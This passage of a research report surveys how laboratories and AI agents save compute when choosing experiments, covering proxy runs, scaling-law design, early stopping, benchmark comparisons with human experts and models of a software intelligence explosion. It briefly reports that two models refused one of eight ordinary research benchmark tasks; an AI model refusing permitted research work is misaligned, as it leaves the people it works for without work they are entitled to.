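| 2 full-size runs | 2 | 0.94 | 1.58 |

The first proxy run provides about 32 times as much information per unit of compute as a full-size run. The next 49 together add only 0.43 bits, and even an unlimited number would provide barely more information than one full-size run.

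The best use of proxies is therefore usually to make a shortlist. If the laboratory runs one proxy for each of 100 recipes and then tests the best ten at full size, it uses the compute of 12 full-size runs instead of 100, about an eightfold saving. With a correlation of 0.8, a little higher than that of the forecasts in the earlier shortlist example, the best of the ten should be nearly as good as the best of all 100. Laboratories already get much of this saving because they use proxies widely.

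### Making the proxy less biased

The maximum rises if the laboratory designs a better proxy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a way to do this that takes little extra compute. Researchers usually compare data recipes by training a small model on each one with identical settings, but before the large run, a laboratory normally tunes the settings to suit the recipe it has chosen. Wang and colleagues compared a well-known dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. The original was better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

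They explain this by looking at a single training step. If the learning rate is *η*, the step changes the loss on test data by approximately

−*η* (*g*ₜ · *g*) + ½ *η*² (*g*ᵀ *H* *g*)

Here *g* is the slope of the loss on the training data, *g*ₜ is the slope on the test data, and *H* describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data match the test data. The second term depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. At an ordinary learning rate it can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets, but at a very small one it nearly disappears.

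Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The models learn little this way, but the aim is only to rank the data. On 23 recipes, the rank correlation between a model with 125 million parameters and a fully tuned one with 1 billion rose above 0.95. The standard learning rate had put many recipes in a very different order. In the simple model, a correlation of 0.95 raises the maximum from 1.20 to 1.68 bits, which is more than two full-size runs provide. The method is specific to comparing data, and the largest models in the test were small by current standards.

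### Improvements that depend on scale

The same correlation won't hold for every kind of change or every jump in size. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the value of several past improvements changes with compute. Most changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about the same share of compute at every size tested. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grew with scale. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, the researchers estimate that the original move to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

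They estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient by 2023 and that, measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain depends on scale. These figures rest on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on published models, which suggested that changes in how fast performance improves with scale had contributed very little.

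*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding but suggests that it may partly reflect researchers' expectation of having more compute every year, which led them to set out to develop methods that work best with a lot of it.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that small experiments may miss important ideas, and that some ideas might even do harm at small scale but help at large scale. Their main example, the Transformer, is less worrying. Its benefit at small scale, a factor of 7.9, is still much larger than that of any later change they tested, most of which saved less than a factor of two. Small runs would have shown that the Transformer was worth pursuing, although they would have greatly underestimated its value.

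An influential rule from 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data turned out to be wrong, partly because the researchers had derived it from small models. A better rule from 2022 performs about the same at the sizes used to develop the first one and does better only at larger sizes. Repeating the small runs, however many times, would not have shown which rule was better. The researchers would have had to run several sizes and compare the trends.

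### Choosing the runs for a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for such a trend. One common version says that the loss falls with training compute *C* as *E* + *A*/*C*^*α*, where *E*, *A* and *α* are unknown. Laboratories train a series of smaller models, fit the unknowns and predict the loss of a model too expensive to test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, treat the choice of these smaller runs as a problem in optimal design. Their method, SL², starts from a list of possible runs with known costs and works as follows:

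1. Do a few of the cheapest runs, about two and a half for each unknown in the formula.
2. Fit the formula from 64 different starting guesses. Several fits may match the results about equally well, so keep all of them, each with a weight and its own margin of error.
3. For each remaining run, calculate how much its result should reduce the expected squared error of the predictions at the large target sizes.
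4. Divide that reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4.
5. Do the run with the highest score, then go back to step 2.

The third step is to calculate the value of information from a possible run, measured by how much it would improve predictions for large models. The calculation counts both the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits as error. After a few small runs, for example, one fit may predict that the loss is about to level off and another that it will keep falling. A run where their predictions differ will help rule one of them out.

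Dividing by compute to the power of 0.4 penalizes large runs less than dividing by compute itself. A run that uses 100 times as much compute needs to reduce the error only about six times as much to get the same score.

Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using runs other researchers had already done. The table averages the results across groups. A score of 1 means perfect predictions for the large models, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average. For six of the groups, the three budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the compute needed for all the available runs. For the other two, where every run needs about the same amount of compute, the budgets are 20%, 35% and 50%.

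| Rule for choosing runs | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Best for finding the formula's unknowns, using only one fit | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Best for the target sizes, using only one fit | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Fitting the formula to all the available runs scored 0.71 on average. In most groups, SL² came close to this score or beat it at 10% of the cost. It can do better because the formulas are only approximate, so many small runs can pull the fit away from the trend at large sizes.

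About 60% of the improvement over random choice comes from using the formula to choose runs that narrow down its unknowns, and most of the rest comes from aiming at the target sizes. Both are established methods in experimental design. Keeping several fits adds little on average. Random choice is a weak comparison because a competent researcher would normally spread the runs over a range of sizes, so the study doesn't show how much SL² would save an experienced team.

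The savings are possible because the formulas have few unknowns. The average number of unknowns per formula ranges from 4 to 29 across the groups, while the lists contain between 36 and 2,702 runs. Without noise, three well-placed runs would be enough to find *E*, *A* and *α*. The laboratory with 1,000 ideas has no such formula. Each idea has its own unknown effect, and learning that a new optimiser helps doesn't show whether a data filter does.

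The formula must also be roughly right. Li and colleagues note that SL² may be unreliable if performance changes abruptly at a size larger than the small runs cover and the formula doesn't allow for it. On the hardest group, where the goal is to predict the best learning rate and batch size, SL² scored only 0.22 with the largest budget, and using all the data scored 0.04.

### Stopping a run early

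A laboratory can also save compute by stopping full-size runs that look unpromising. Zhao and colleagues used 682 real training runs to test how well language models can forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%. They gave the models the early curve, the settings, a description and some of the code. They scored a forecast 0 if it was no better than assuming the metric would stay where it was, and 1 if it was perfect.

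On ordinary pretraining runs, which produce smooth loss curves, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70. A specialised curve-fitting program given only the curve scored 0.66, so the additional information helped only slightly. On reinforcement learning runs, where the reward is much noisier, Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the curve fitter 0.13. The best general method for forecasting failure caught only 41% of failing runs in advance when allowed false alarms on one healthy run in five.

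The researchers then replayed ten groups of pretraining runs that differed in their settings, as if they had stopped every run at 20% and finished only the ones with the best forecasts. If a group has *n* runs and the laboratory finishes one, it uses 0.2 + 0.8/*n* of the compute needed to finish them all, or 28% for ten runs. The run GPT-5.6 Sol chose had a final loss that was on average within 1% of the group's best, measured as a share of the group's range of final losses. Matching that quality by keeping the runs that were ahead when stopped required finishing a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in another. The forecasts therefore reduced total compute by 33.5% and 42.6%, respectively.

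Successive halving is probably a better comparison, since many laboratories could use it without a forecaster. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the leading half of the runs at 20% of training, the leading quarter at 35% and a single run at 50%. The chosen run's loss was at most about 0.007 worse than the best, which is about the difference a change of seed makes. Based on the group sizes, this would use about 38% and 43% of the compute needed to finish every run, while GPT-5.6 Sol's choices used 29% and 36%. Compared with successive halving, the saving from forecasts falls to roughly 23% and 15%.

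The main risk of stopping runs early is losing the one that would have finished best. In one collection of six groups, with a quarter of the runs finished, keeping the current leaders stopped 8% of the runs that would have ended close to the best. That was the minimum possible, because there were more good runs than places. Choosing by GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts stopped 14% of them, and choosing by Opus 5's stopped 31%, even though Opus 5's forecasts for these runs were slightly more accurate overall. This can happen because an error that affects a whole group equally makes the forecasts less accurate without changing which runs are chosen, while a small error on one run can put the wrong run first.

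Forecasts are most valuable when something will change after the early part of the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that were almost identical for the first 20% of training, then froze or unfroze some of the weights in one model of each pair. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the eventual winner in all 36 pairs and Opus 5 in 35. Without the description, both did about as well as guessing. The effects were large, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 could rank subtler changes.

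On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, the forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead. On pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stood out, but it was one of several forecasters compared on only ten groups of runs, so some of its advantage may be luck.

### The winner's curse

When someone picks the best of many noisy results, luck has probably helped the winner. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 100 candidates are equally good and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, the highest score averages about 2.5σ above the truth. If a benchmark's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 100 identical recipes will on average seem about five points better than the mean.

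If the laboratory with 1,000 ideas tests each one once, the best result will show the loss falling by about 0.033 on average. The idea that produced it has only about a 15% chance of being one of the ten that help, so its expected benefit is about 0.0015, less than a twentieth of the measured improvement.

When the candidates really differ, it still makes sense to pick the one with the highest score, but the laboratory should discount its lead. If the true differences are as large as the noise, the laboratory should cut the lead in half.

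Proxies and early stopping let a laboratory compare many more candidates, so luck inflates the winner's measured benefit more. The laboratory can correct this with little extra compute by running the winner again with new seeds. It should estimate the benefit from the new results alone, because the luck that helped the candidate win doesn't carry over to them.

### Using the same test questions again and again

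Retraining a candidate with new random seeds doesn't remove errors that come from the test questions. Laboratories usually compare candidates on one fixed set of questions, called a validation set. A candidate that happens to suit those questions will look better than it is, however many times the laboratory retrains it.

A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many comparisons a validation set can support. With *m* questions and *K* models chosen in advance, the chance that any measured accuracy is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

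2*K* exp(−2*mε*²)

Suppose the laboratory wants 95% confidence that every model's measured accuracy is within two percentage points of its true accuracy. A set of 5,000 questions guarantees this for only one model, 10,000 questions for about 74 models, and 20,000 questions for about 220,000 models.

The guarantee is much weaker if the laboratory uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose it learns only whether each new model beat the last one. The number of possible next models doubles with each result, and the guarantee has to cover every model the laboratory might have tried. The 10,000 questions then support only 6 models in a row, and the 20,000 questions support 17. These figures are for the worst case. A laboratory that tries changes for good independent reasons will usually fit the validation set much less closely than an automated search that keeps whatever raises the score.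 Still, adaptive design saves runs but reduces the number of models for which the guarantee holds.

The safest way to check a forecasting model is to test it on data that nobody could have used when designing it. Zhao and colleagues trained their own small model to forecast runs, and they acknowledge that they chose its training method after seeing its test scores, which were 0.69 on pretraining runs and 0.61 on fine-tuning runs. They then tested the same model on 129 runs that other people had started after its training was finished, and it scored 0.72. The new runs were mostly pretraining, so the fairest comparison is with 0.69, and there is no sign that reusing the test data had inflated that score.

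## Measured gains when AI systems choose the experiments

Most of the savings so far are calculations for a laboratory that knows its noise level and hit rate. By late 2026, researchers had also measured what AI systems gain by choosing experiments well within a fixed budget. In one test, a language model that picked which programs to run saved over a third of an agent's GPU time. In another, the best model matched human experts' results using less than half as much compute.

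### Choosing one candidate in fifteen

When training is slow, an AI research agent that does one run at a time can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). A poor candidate can therefore waste a noticeable share of the budget.

Foster and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick good candidate programs before the agent ran any of them. Their agent repeatedly modifies its best program so far and runs the new version. It normally writes one new version at each step, but in the experiment it wrote 15. A language model compared the 15 versions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The language model could read the candidates' code, earlier programs and those programs' scores.

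In another version of the experiment, the language model could run pilot experiments before choosing. It had about five minutes at each step for these proxy runs, which could, for example, make fewer passes through the training data. Time spent on pilots counted toward the same 24-hour budget as the full runs.

The agent worked on 20 tasks from published machine learning papers, with one GPU for 24 hours and ten repeats of each task. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the programs and chose between them. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent has had on a task, and 1 matches the best published result. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

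| How the agent chose from 15 candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Language model reads the code | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Language model also does pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Highest validation score, after running all 15 | 0.748 | – |
| Highest test score, after running all 15 | 0.759 | – |

Choosing a candidate at random gives the same score, on average, as writing only one, so the first row is also the ordinary agent's score. A compute multiplier is the compute the reference experimenter needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the other experimenter needs. Compared with the ordinary agent, choosing by reading the code gave a compute multiplier of 1.61, and choosing by running pilots gave 1.55.

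The improvement in score is modest and the evidence for it is not strong. On a randomly picked task, a random run with the chooser beats a random run without it about 59% of the time. The 95% intervals for both versions only just exclude 50%. The saving in time looks more impressive because the agent is improving slowly by the end of the day. The agent whose chooser only read code reached 0.684 after 15 hours and took another nine to reach 0.711.

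These times exclude the time the language model spent reading and comparing the candidates, which was about 40 minutes per day of running. Including it lowers the score from 0.711 to 0.708.

The pilots helped because they made the choices more accurate. On 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, GPT-5 picked the better one 64.7% of the time by reading them and 78.5% after five minutes of pilots. Four hours of pilots raised its accuracy only to 84.0%, as one would expect if the pilots are biased as well as noisy. Pilots on the full training data were more reliable than those on a sample of it. Pilots that dropped the learning-rate schedule to save time were often misleading.

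Language models also tended to stop with much of the five minutes left, so Foster and colleagues told them they had nine times as long as they really did.

### What a perfect chooser would have gained

The last two rows of the table show what the agent could do if it knew how all 15 candidates would score. Foster and colleagues got these figures by running every candidate, keeping the best and counting only that run as the agent's. An agent with this knowledge is called an oracle, and its advantage over random choice measures the value of perfect information.

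A chooser with perfect foresight about validation scores would have gained 0.064. The chooser that only read code achieved 42% of that gain and the chooser with pilots 70%, so perfect foresight would have gained only about 1.4 times as much as pilots did. Compared with the oracle that saw test scores, the shares are 36% and 60%. That oracle probably slightly overstates the possible gain, because it was graded on the same test data it used to choose and so benefited from lucky scores.

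The two oracles are close together, so the agent would lose little by trusting its validation scores. Foster and colleagues had used Hambardzumyan and colleagues' evaluation procedure, which scores every candidate on the same data and hides the answers from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation had misled agents in earlier studies, and that most of the memorising of validation data that people had suspected had not happened.

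The ceiling applies to greedy choice from this particular pool, and we can infer little from it about research skill in general. The oracle always takes the candidate with the best current score, but a program that does badly at first may be a better starting point for later changes. A chooser that could recognise such programs might beat the oracle. All the candidates came from the same fairly small language model, and someone with better ideas would have a better pool to choose from. The chooser also could not pick which earlier program to build on or ask for a full run just to learn something.

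### Comparing models with human experts

TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, compares models with people. It has eight tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, pretraining a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model taking the test describes experiments in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them on one GPU and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of GPU time, not counting time spent thinking, and 120 hours overall.

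Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before they began, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt became the reference. Each model made six attempts per task.

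The compute multiplier for an attempt compares how long the model and the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores. The one with the lower score is counted as taking the full 40 hours, and the other as taking only the time it needed to first reach that score. If a model needed 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean over attempts and tasks.

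This comparison doesn't work for models much weaker than the experts or clearly better than them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0. They then use models that overlap with both references to convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

| Experimenter | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts |
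|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight. Scoring all models on the other seven hardly changes the results.

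The comparison is also stricter for the models than it looks. A model's score is the average of all six of its attempts, while a score of 1 represents the best human attempt at each task, so a typical expert would have scored below 1.

### Less compute or a better result

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The final score has not accelerated and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold, while the final score rose about 60%.

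Both trends can be real. When progress has become very slow, a slightly better experimenter reaches the same score much sooner, as in Foster and colleagues' experiment. But the way Jaffe and Sherburn count compute probably exaggerates this effect. Suppose two attempts both make nearly all their progress in the first 10 hours, and one ends very slightly ahead. That attempt gets a multiplier of about 4 over the other. If a tiny change in the final scores puts it behind, its multiplier falls to about 0.25.

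Averaging over many attempts smooths out these jumps. Still, the leading models passed the experts during the period of rapid growth, when small improvements in score would have the largest effect on the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn checked that the doubling time changes little if they use other reference models or leave out the newest ones, but those checks don't address this problem.

The multiplier applies to serial compute, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean that half as many GPUs could reach that score in the same time, because extra GPUs don't add rounds in which to learn from results.

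### What the experts still did better

In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually tested one change at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and cancelled between one and two of them, while the experts proposed 49 and cancelled five.

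So the best models did better than the experts without following basic statistical practice. This may have done little harm on TasteVal because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low-noise scoring. On noisier problems, a model that worked the same way could lose much of its advantage, but this should be easy to correct.

Noise also limits how well anyone can predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the attempts, given the earlier experiments and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change between successive scores. Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.608. To estimate the unavoidable error, they reran 24 of the experiments nine times each, and estimated that even someone who knew every experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. The best models' error was about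 halfway between these two figures. The real minimum is probably higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out variation in how the coding agent implements the same description.

### More thinking, and less feedback

If better thinking can replace runs, a model that thinks longer should need less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on Opus 5.0 and found that its multiplier rose with each higher setting of reasoning effort. They then stopped it from idling between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It needed 1.38 times less compute than with the ordinary maximum setting, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18 and so includes no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 often wrote numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for stopping an experiment and searched the literature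 more widely.

In another test, on four of the tasks, the models worked without the scoring rule, the validation data or any scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had known the scoring rule, so these figures understate how well the models would compare with people working under the same conditions. But much real research lacks a clear scoring rule, and without one the models had to invent their own tests. Opus 4.5 usually took its test data from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score badly.

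Jaffe and Sherburn list several other reasons why the multiplier might be too high for real AI research. The tasks need only one GPU, give quick feedback, require no coordination with colleagues and come with the problem already chosen. The successful attempts also relied on fairly ordinary ideas. In a sample of 540 final submissions from models, none contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so 40 hours may be too short for invention.

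Other things could make the multiplier too low. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so the model could have made about 32 attempts for the same money. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to get the best performance out of the models. Separating the experimenter from the programmer doesn't seem to matter much, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

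The benchmark's tasks are unpublished so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how closely the tasks resemble real research. That matters because forecasters could use the multiplier as an input to models of AI takeoff.

### Do language models learn from the results?

Adaptive design is useful only if the experimenter changes its beliefs when results come in. A simple test is to give it false results, as Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) did in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They had a language model look for genes that affect a chosen property of a cell when switched off. The model could test 128 of more than 18,000 genes in each of five rounds. In the control condition, they shuffled the results so that each gene the model tested was paired with a random outcome.

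Shuffling the results made no difference. Averaged over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 of the genes with the real results and 54 with shuffled ones. Two small open models also did slightly better with shuffled ones. Picking genes at random found 30, so Claude's advantage must have come from what it already knew about genes.

The real results did contain useful information. Linear UCB, a standard bandit method that favours options with high or uncertain predicted rewards, found 84 genes on average. It used numerical descriptions of the genes, so the result for one gene also informed its predictions for similar ones.

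Part of the problem seems to be that language models don't keep their beliefs consistent with what they have been told. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, studied this in the game of 20 Questions, where the player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Their program, BED-LLM, does the following at each turn:

1. Ask a language model for a varied list of possible answers.
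2. Ask it whether each one fits the replies so far, and remove those that don't.
3. Ask it for several candidate questions.
4. Calculate the expected information gain of each question, using the model's own estimates of how each possible answer would lead to a yes or a no.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.

The table gives the average success rate over six language models and three categories (animals, celebrities and things).

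| How the program chose questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Language model asks whatever it thinks best | 30% |
| Same, but it writes out its reasoning first | 40% |
| BED-LLM without step 2 | 27% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgement | 39% |
| Question that splits the remaining answers most evenly | 55% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |

Calculating the information gain doesn't help if the beliefs it is based on are wrong. Without step 2, the models kept considering answers that contradicted earlier replies, and the program did no better than plain prompting. The same models could spot most of the contradictions when asked about one answer at a time, so, like the agents in LabBench, they failed to apply knowledge they had.

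The even-split rule does worse than BED-LLM because it treats vague questions as informative. Asking whether a celebrity prefers one style of heavy metal to another might divide the list in half, but nobody could answer reliably, so the reply would provide almost no information.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the explicit calculation doesn't always help. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested a rebuilt version of BED-LLM with two model sizes and two categories, animals and plants. In one of the four combinations, it did worse than plain prompting. It was also 25 to 36 times slower than a model trained to ask informative questions directly, though this would matter little in AI research, where a run can take days. Training a model to ask such questions more than doubled the success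 rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

Newer models seem to learn something from experiments. In *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies a small data-processing program with four options that can each be on or off. It sees the scores of two of the 16 combinations, chooses eight more to measure and predicts the rest. Ning and colleagues grade the predicted effect of each option in every setting. A grade of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the errors are at least as large as the effects.

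Each agent's predictions were compared with those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same measurements. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the Gaussian process by 0.147. The larger V4 Pro was level with it over all 12 attempts because one produced no usable answer. Over the other 11, V4 Pro was 0.063 ahead. The agents could also read the program's code, so some of their advantage may come from understanding the program rather than from using the measurements well.

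Ning and colleagues also found that a method can pick the best combination without accurately estimating the effect of each option. Another statistical method picked the best combination on 15 of 22 datasets, but on 13 of those 15 it was badly wrong about the effect of at least one option. Such errors should concern an experimenter who plans to build on the result, though perhaps not one who only wants the best combination.

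Foster and colleagues' tests also suggest that recent models use past results. GPT-5 chose more accurately when it saw more earlier programs and their scores. When GPT-5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained their choices without citing any earlier scores, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 81% when they cited at least five. However, cases with plenty of relevant evidence may be easier. None of these 2026 studies shuffled the scores among the programs. Shuffling them would show how much of the improvement comes from the scores and how much from reading more code.

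### Fewer attempts for the same result

Agents also have to decide when to abandon a line of research and try another. Andrej Karpathy's widely copied AutoResearch repeatedly edits one program, keeping each change that improves the score and undoing the others, so it doesn't really make this decision. The agent in *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a branching tree of written plans, including ones it has not tried yet.

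At each step, the agent chooses a branch with probability proportional to

*Q*^*α*, with *α* = 1/(share of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

where *Q* is the average score of the attempts on that branch so far. With the whole budget left, *α* is 1, and a branch that has scored twice as well is twice as likely to be chosen. With a quarter left, *α* is 4, and the same branch is 16 times as likely. The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branches towards the end, when there is little time left to use what it would learn elsewhere.

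On 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored an average of 0.774 with 13.3 attempts, while AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27.0. Much of the difference in score came from one task, without which the scores were 0.753 and 0.727. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once on each of these tasks, so the better evidence comes from six programming tasks that they repeated three times with a smaller model. Both methods scored 0.436 on those tasks, but PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts (21.6 versus 28.4).

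The reduction doesn't directly translate into saved compute. An attempt is a full cycle of coding, experiments and analysis, and may include many runs. Yu and colleagues gave both agents the same number of tokens but did not equalise GPU time. PrimeScientist also spends some of its tokens on planning, which leaves fewer for attempts. A fairer measure of efficiency is the number of attempts each agent needed to reach 90% of the other's best score, and PrimeScientist needed fewer on five of six tasks.

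The rule for choosing branches seems to matter less than having good plans to choose from. On eight tasks, again with one search per task, the agent averaged 0.598 with its own rule and 0.546 when it chose branches at random. In repeated searches with the smaller model, it averaged 0.537 with its own rule and 0.502 at random. Keeping *α* fixed at 3, a moderate preference for better branches, gave 0.452, which is worse than choosing at random. There is no obvious reason for that, so chance probably explains part of each of these differences.

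### Gains in other sciences

Much larger gains are possible when there are many options and few are good. In Gupta and colleagues' gene datasets, Linear UCB found 1.5 to 4.6 times as many of the genes as random choice did. Matching those results with random choice would take about 1.5 to 4.6 times as many experiments. On three collections of molecules, Linear UCB found 2.6 to 3.6 times as many as random choice.

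Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, which many laboratories use to plan experiments, was less dependable. It found 5.8 times as many genes as random choice on one dataset, but fewer than random choice on the other four, sometimes only slightly. On the molecules it did 1.2 to 1.9 times as well as random choice. The outcome depends on whether genes or molecules that the program rates as similar actually behave alike.

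The best result on any gene dataset came from combining a language model's knowledge with a simple rule. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4 named five promising genes, and a program tested the most similar genes that hadn't been tested yet. On the dataset where the Gaussian process did best, this found 179 genes with the effect, 7.5 times as many as random choice. When the program picked the five genes at random instead, it found only 76. With perfect foresight, all 640 genes the agent could test would have had the effect, 27 times as many as with random choice. This multiple is so high because fewer than 4% of the genes have the effect.

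Ross King's work on robot scientists, an early form of self-driving laboratory, shows how much a gain depends on the comparison. In 2004, King and colleagues reported that their robot's method of choosing experiments on yeast genes cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random and a third as much as always doing the cheapest experiment, but performed about as well as people did.

### Comparing the gains

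No two of these studies use the same baseline, so their multipliers can't be ranked or multiplied together. Random choice is a natural baseline for an agent that would otherwise run whatever it writes first, but it is a weak one for comparison with human researchers, as with the tests of SL². The studies also differ in what they hold fixed, and only some count GPU time.

| Study | Baseline | Held fixed | Gain |
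|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, reading code | Random choice from 15 candidates | Agent, language model, 24 GPU-hours | Score 0.684 to 0.711, or the same score with 38% less time |
| Foster and colleagues, with pilots | Random choice from 15 candidates | Agent, language model, 24 GPU-hours including pilots | Score 0.684 to 0.729, or the same score with 35% less time |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 5.5 | Best human attempt at each task | Problem, coding agent, 40 GPU-hours | 2.3 times less compute, final score 1.14 times as high |
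| Jaffe and Sherburn, extra thinking | Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum effort | Problem, coding agent, 40 GPU-hours | 1.38 times less compute, not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues, repeated searches | AutoResearch | Language model and tokens, but not GPU time | 24% fewer attempts at the same score |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Same language model asking freely | 20 questions | Success rate 30% to 71% |
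| Ning and colleagues | Gaussian process | The measurements | Grade higher by 0.147 (V4 Flash) or unchanged (V4 Pro) |
| Gupta and colleagues, Linear UCB | Random choice of genes | 640 experiments | 1.5 to 4.6 times as many genes found |
| King's robot scientist | Random choice, cheapest experiment, people | Set of yeast genes | 100 times cheaper, 3 times cheaper, about equal |

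## What the limits imply for AI progress at fixed compute

Forecasters have tried to calculate how fast AI could improve if laboratories had far more and better researchers but no more compute for experiments. Under some of their equations, progress never exceeds about twice today's pace, while under others it keeps accelerating until it nears physical limits. Much of the difference comes from where skill in choosing experiments enters the equations.

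### When compute caps the value of thinking

Economists often use a constant-elasticity function to describe production with two inputs that can partly replace each other. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies it to AI research:

*Y* = [*w* *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) *K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *L* is the amount of thinking and *K* is compute, all relative to today. The weight *w* is the importance of thinking today. Here *ρ* is a measure of how easily thinking replaces compute, not a correlation.

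If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, so *Y* can never exceed (1 − *w*)^(1/*ρ*) times *K*. Davidson assumes equal weights, so at today's compute the ceiling is 2^(−1/*ρ*). The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's.

| *ρ* | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
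| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson's main example is *ρ* = −0.2, where progress can reach at most about 30 times today's pace, however clever the researchers are. Estimates of *ρ* from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

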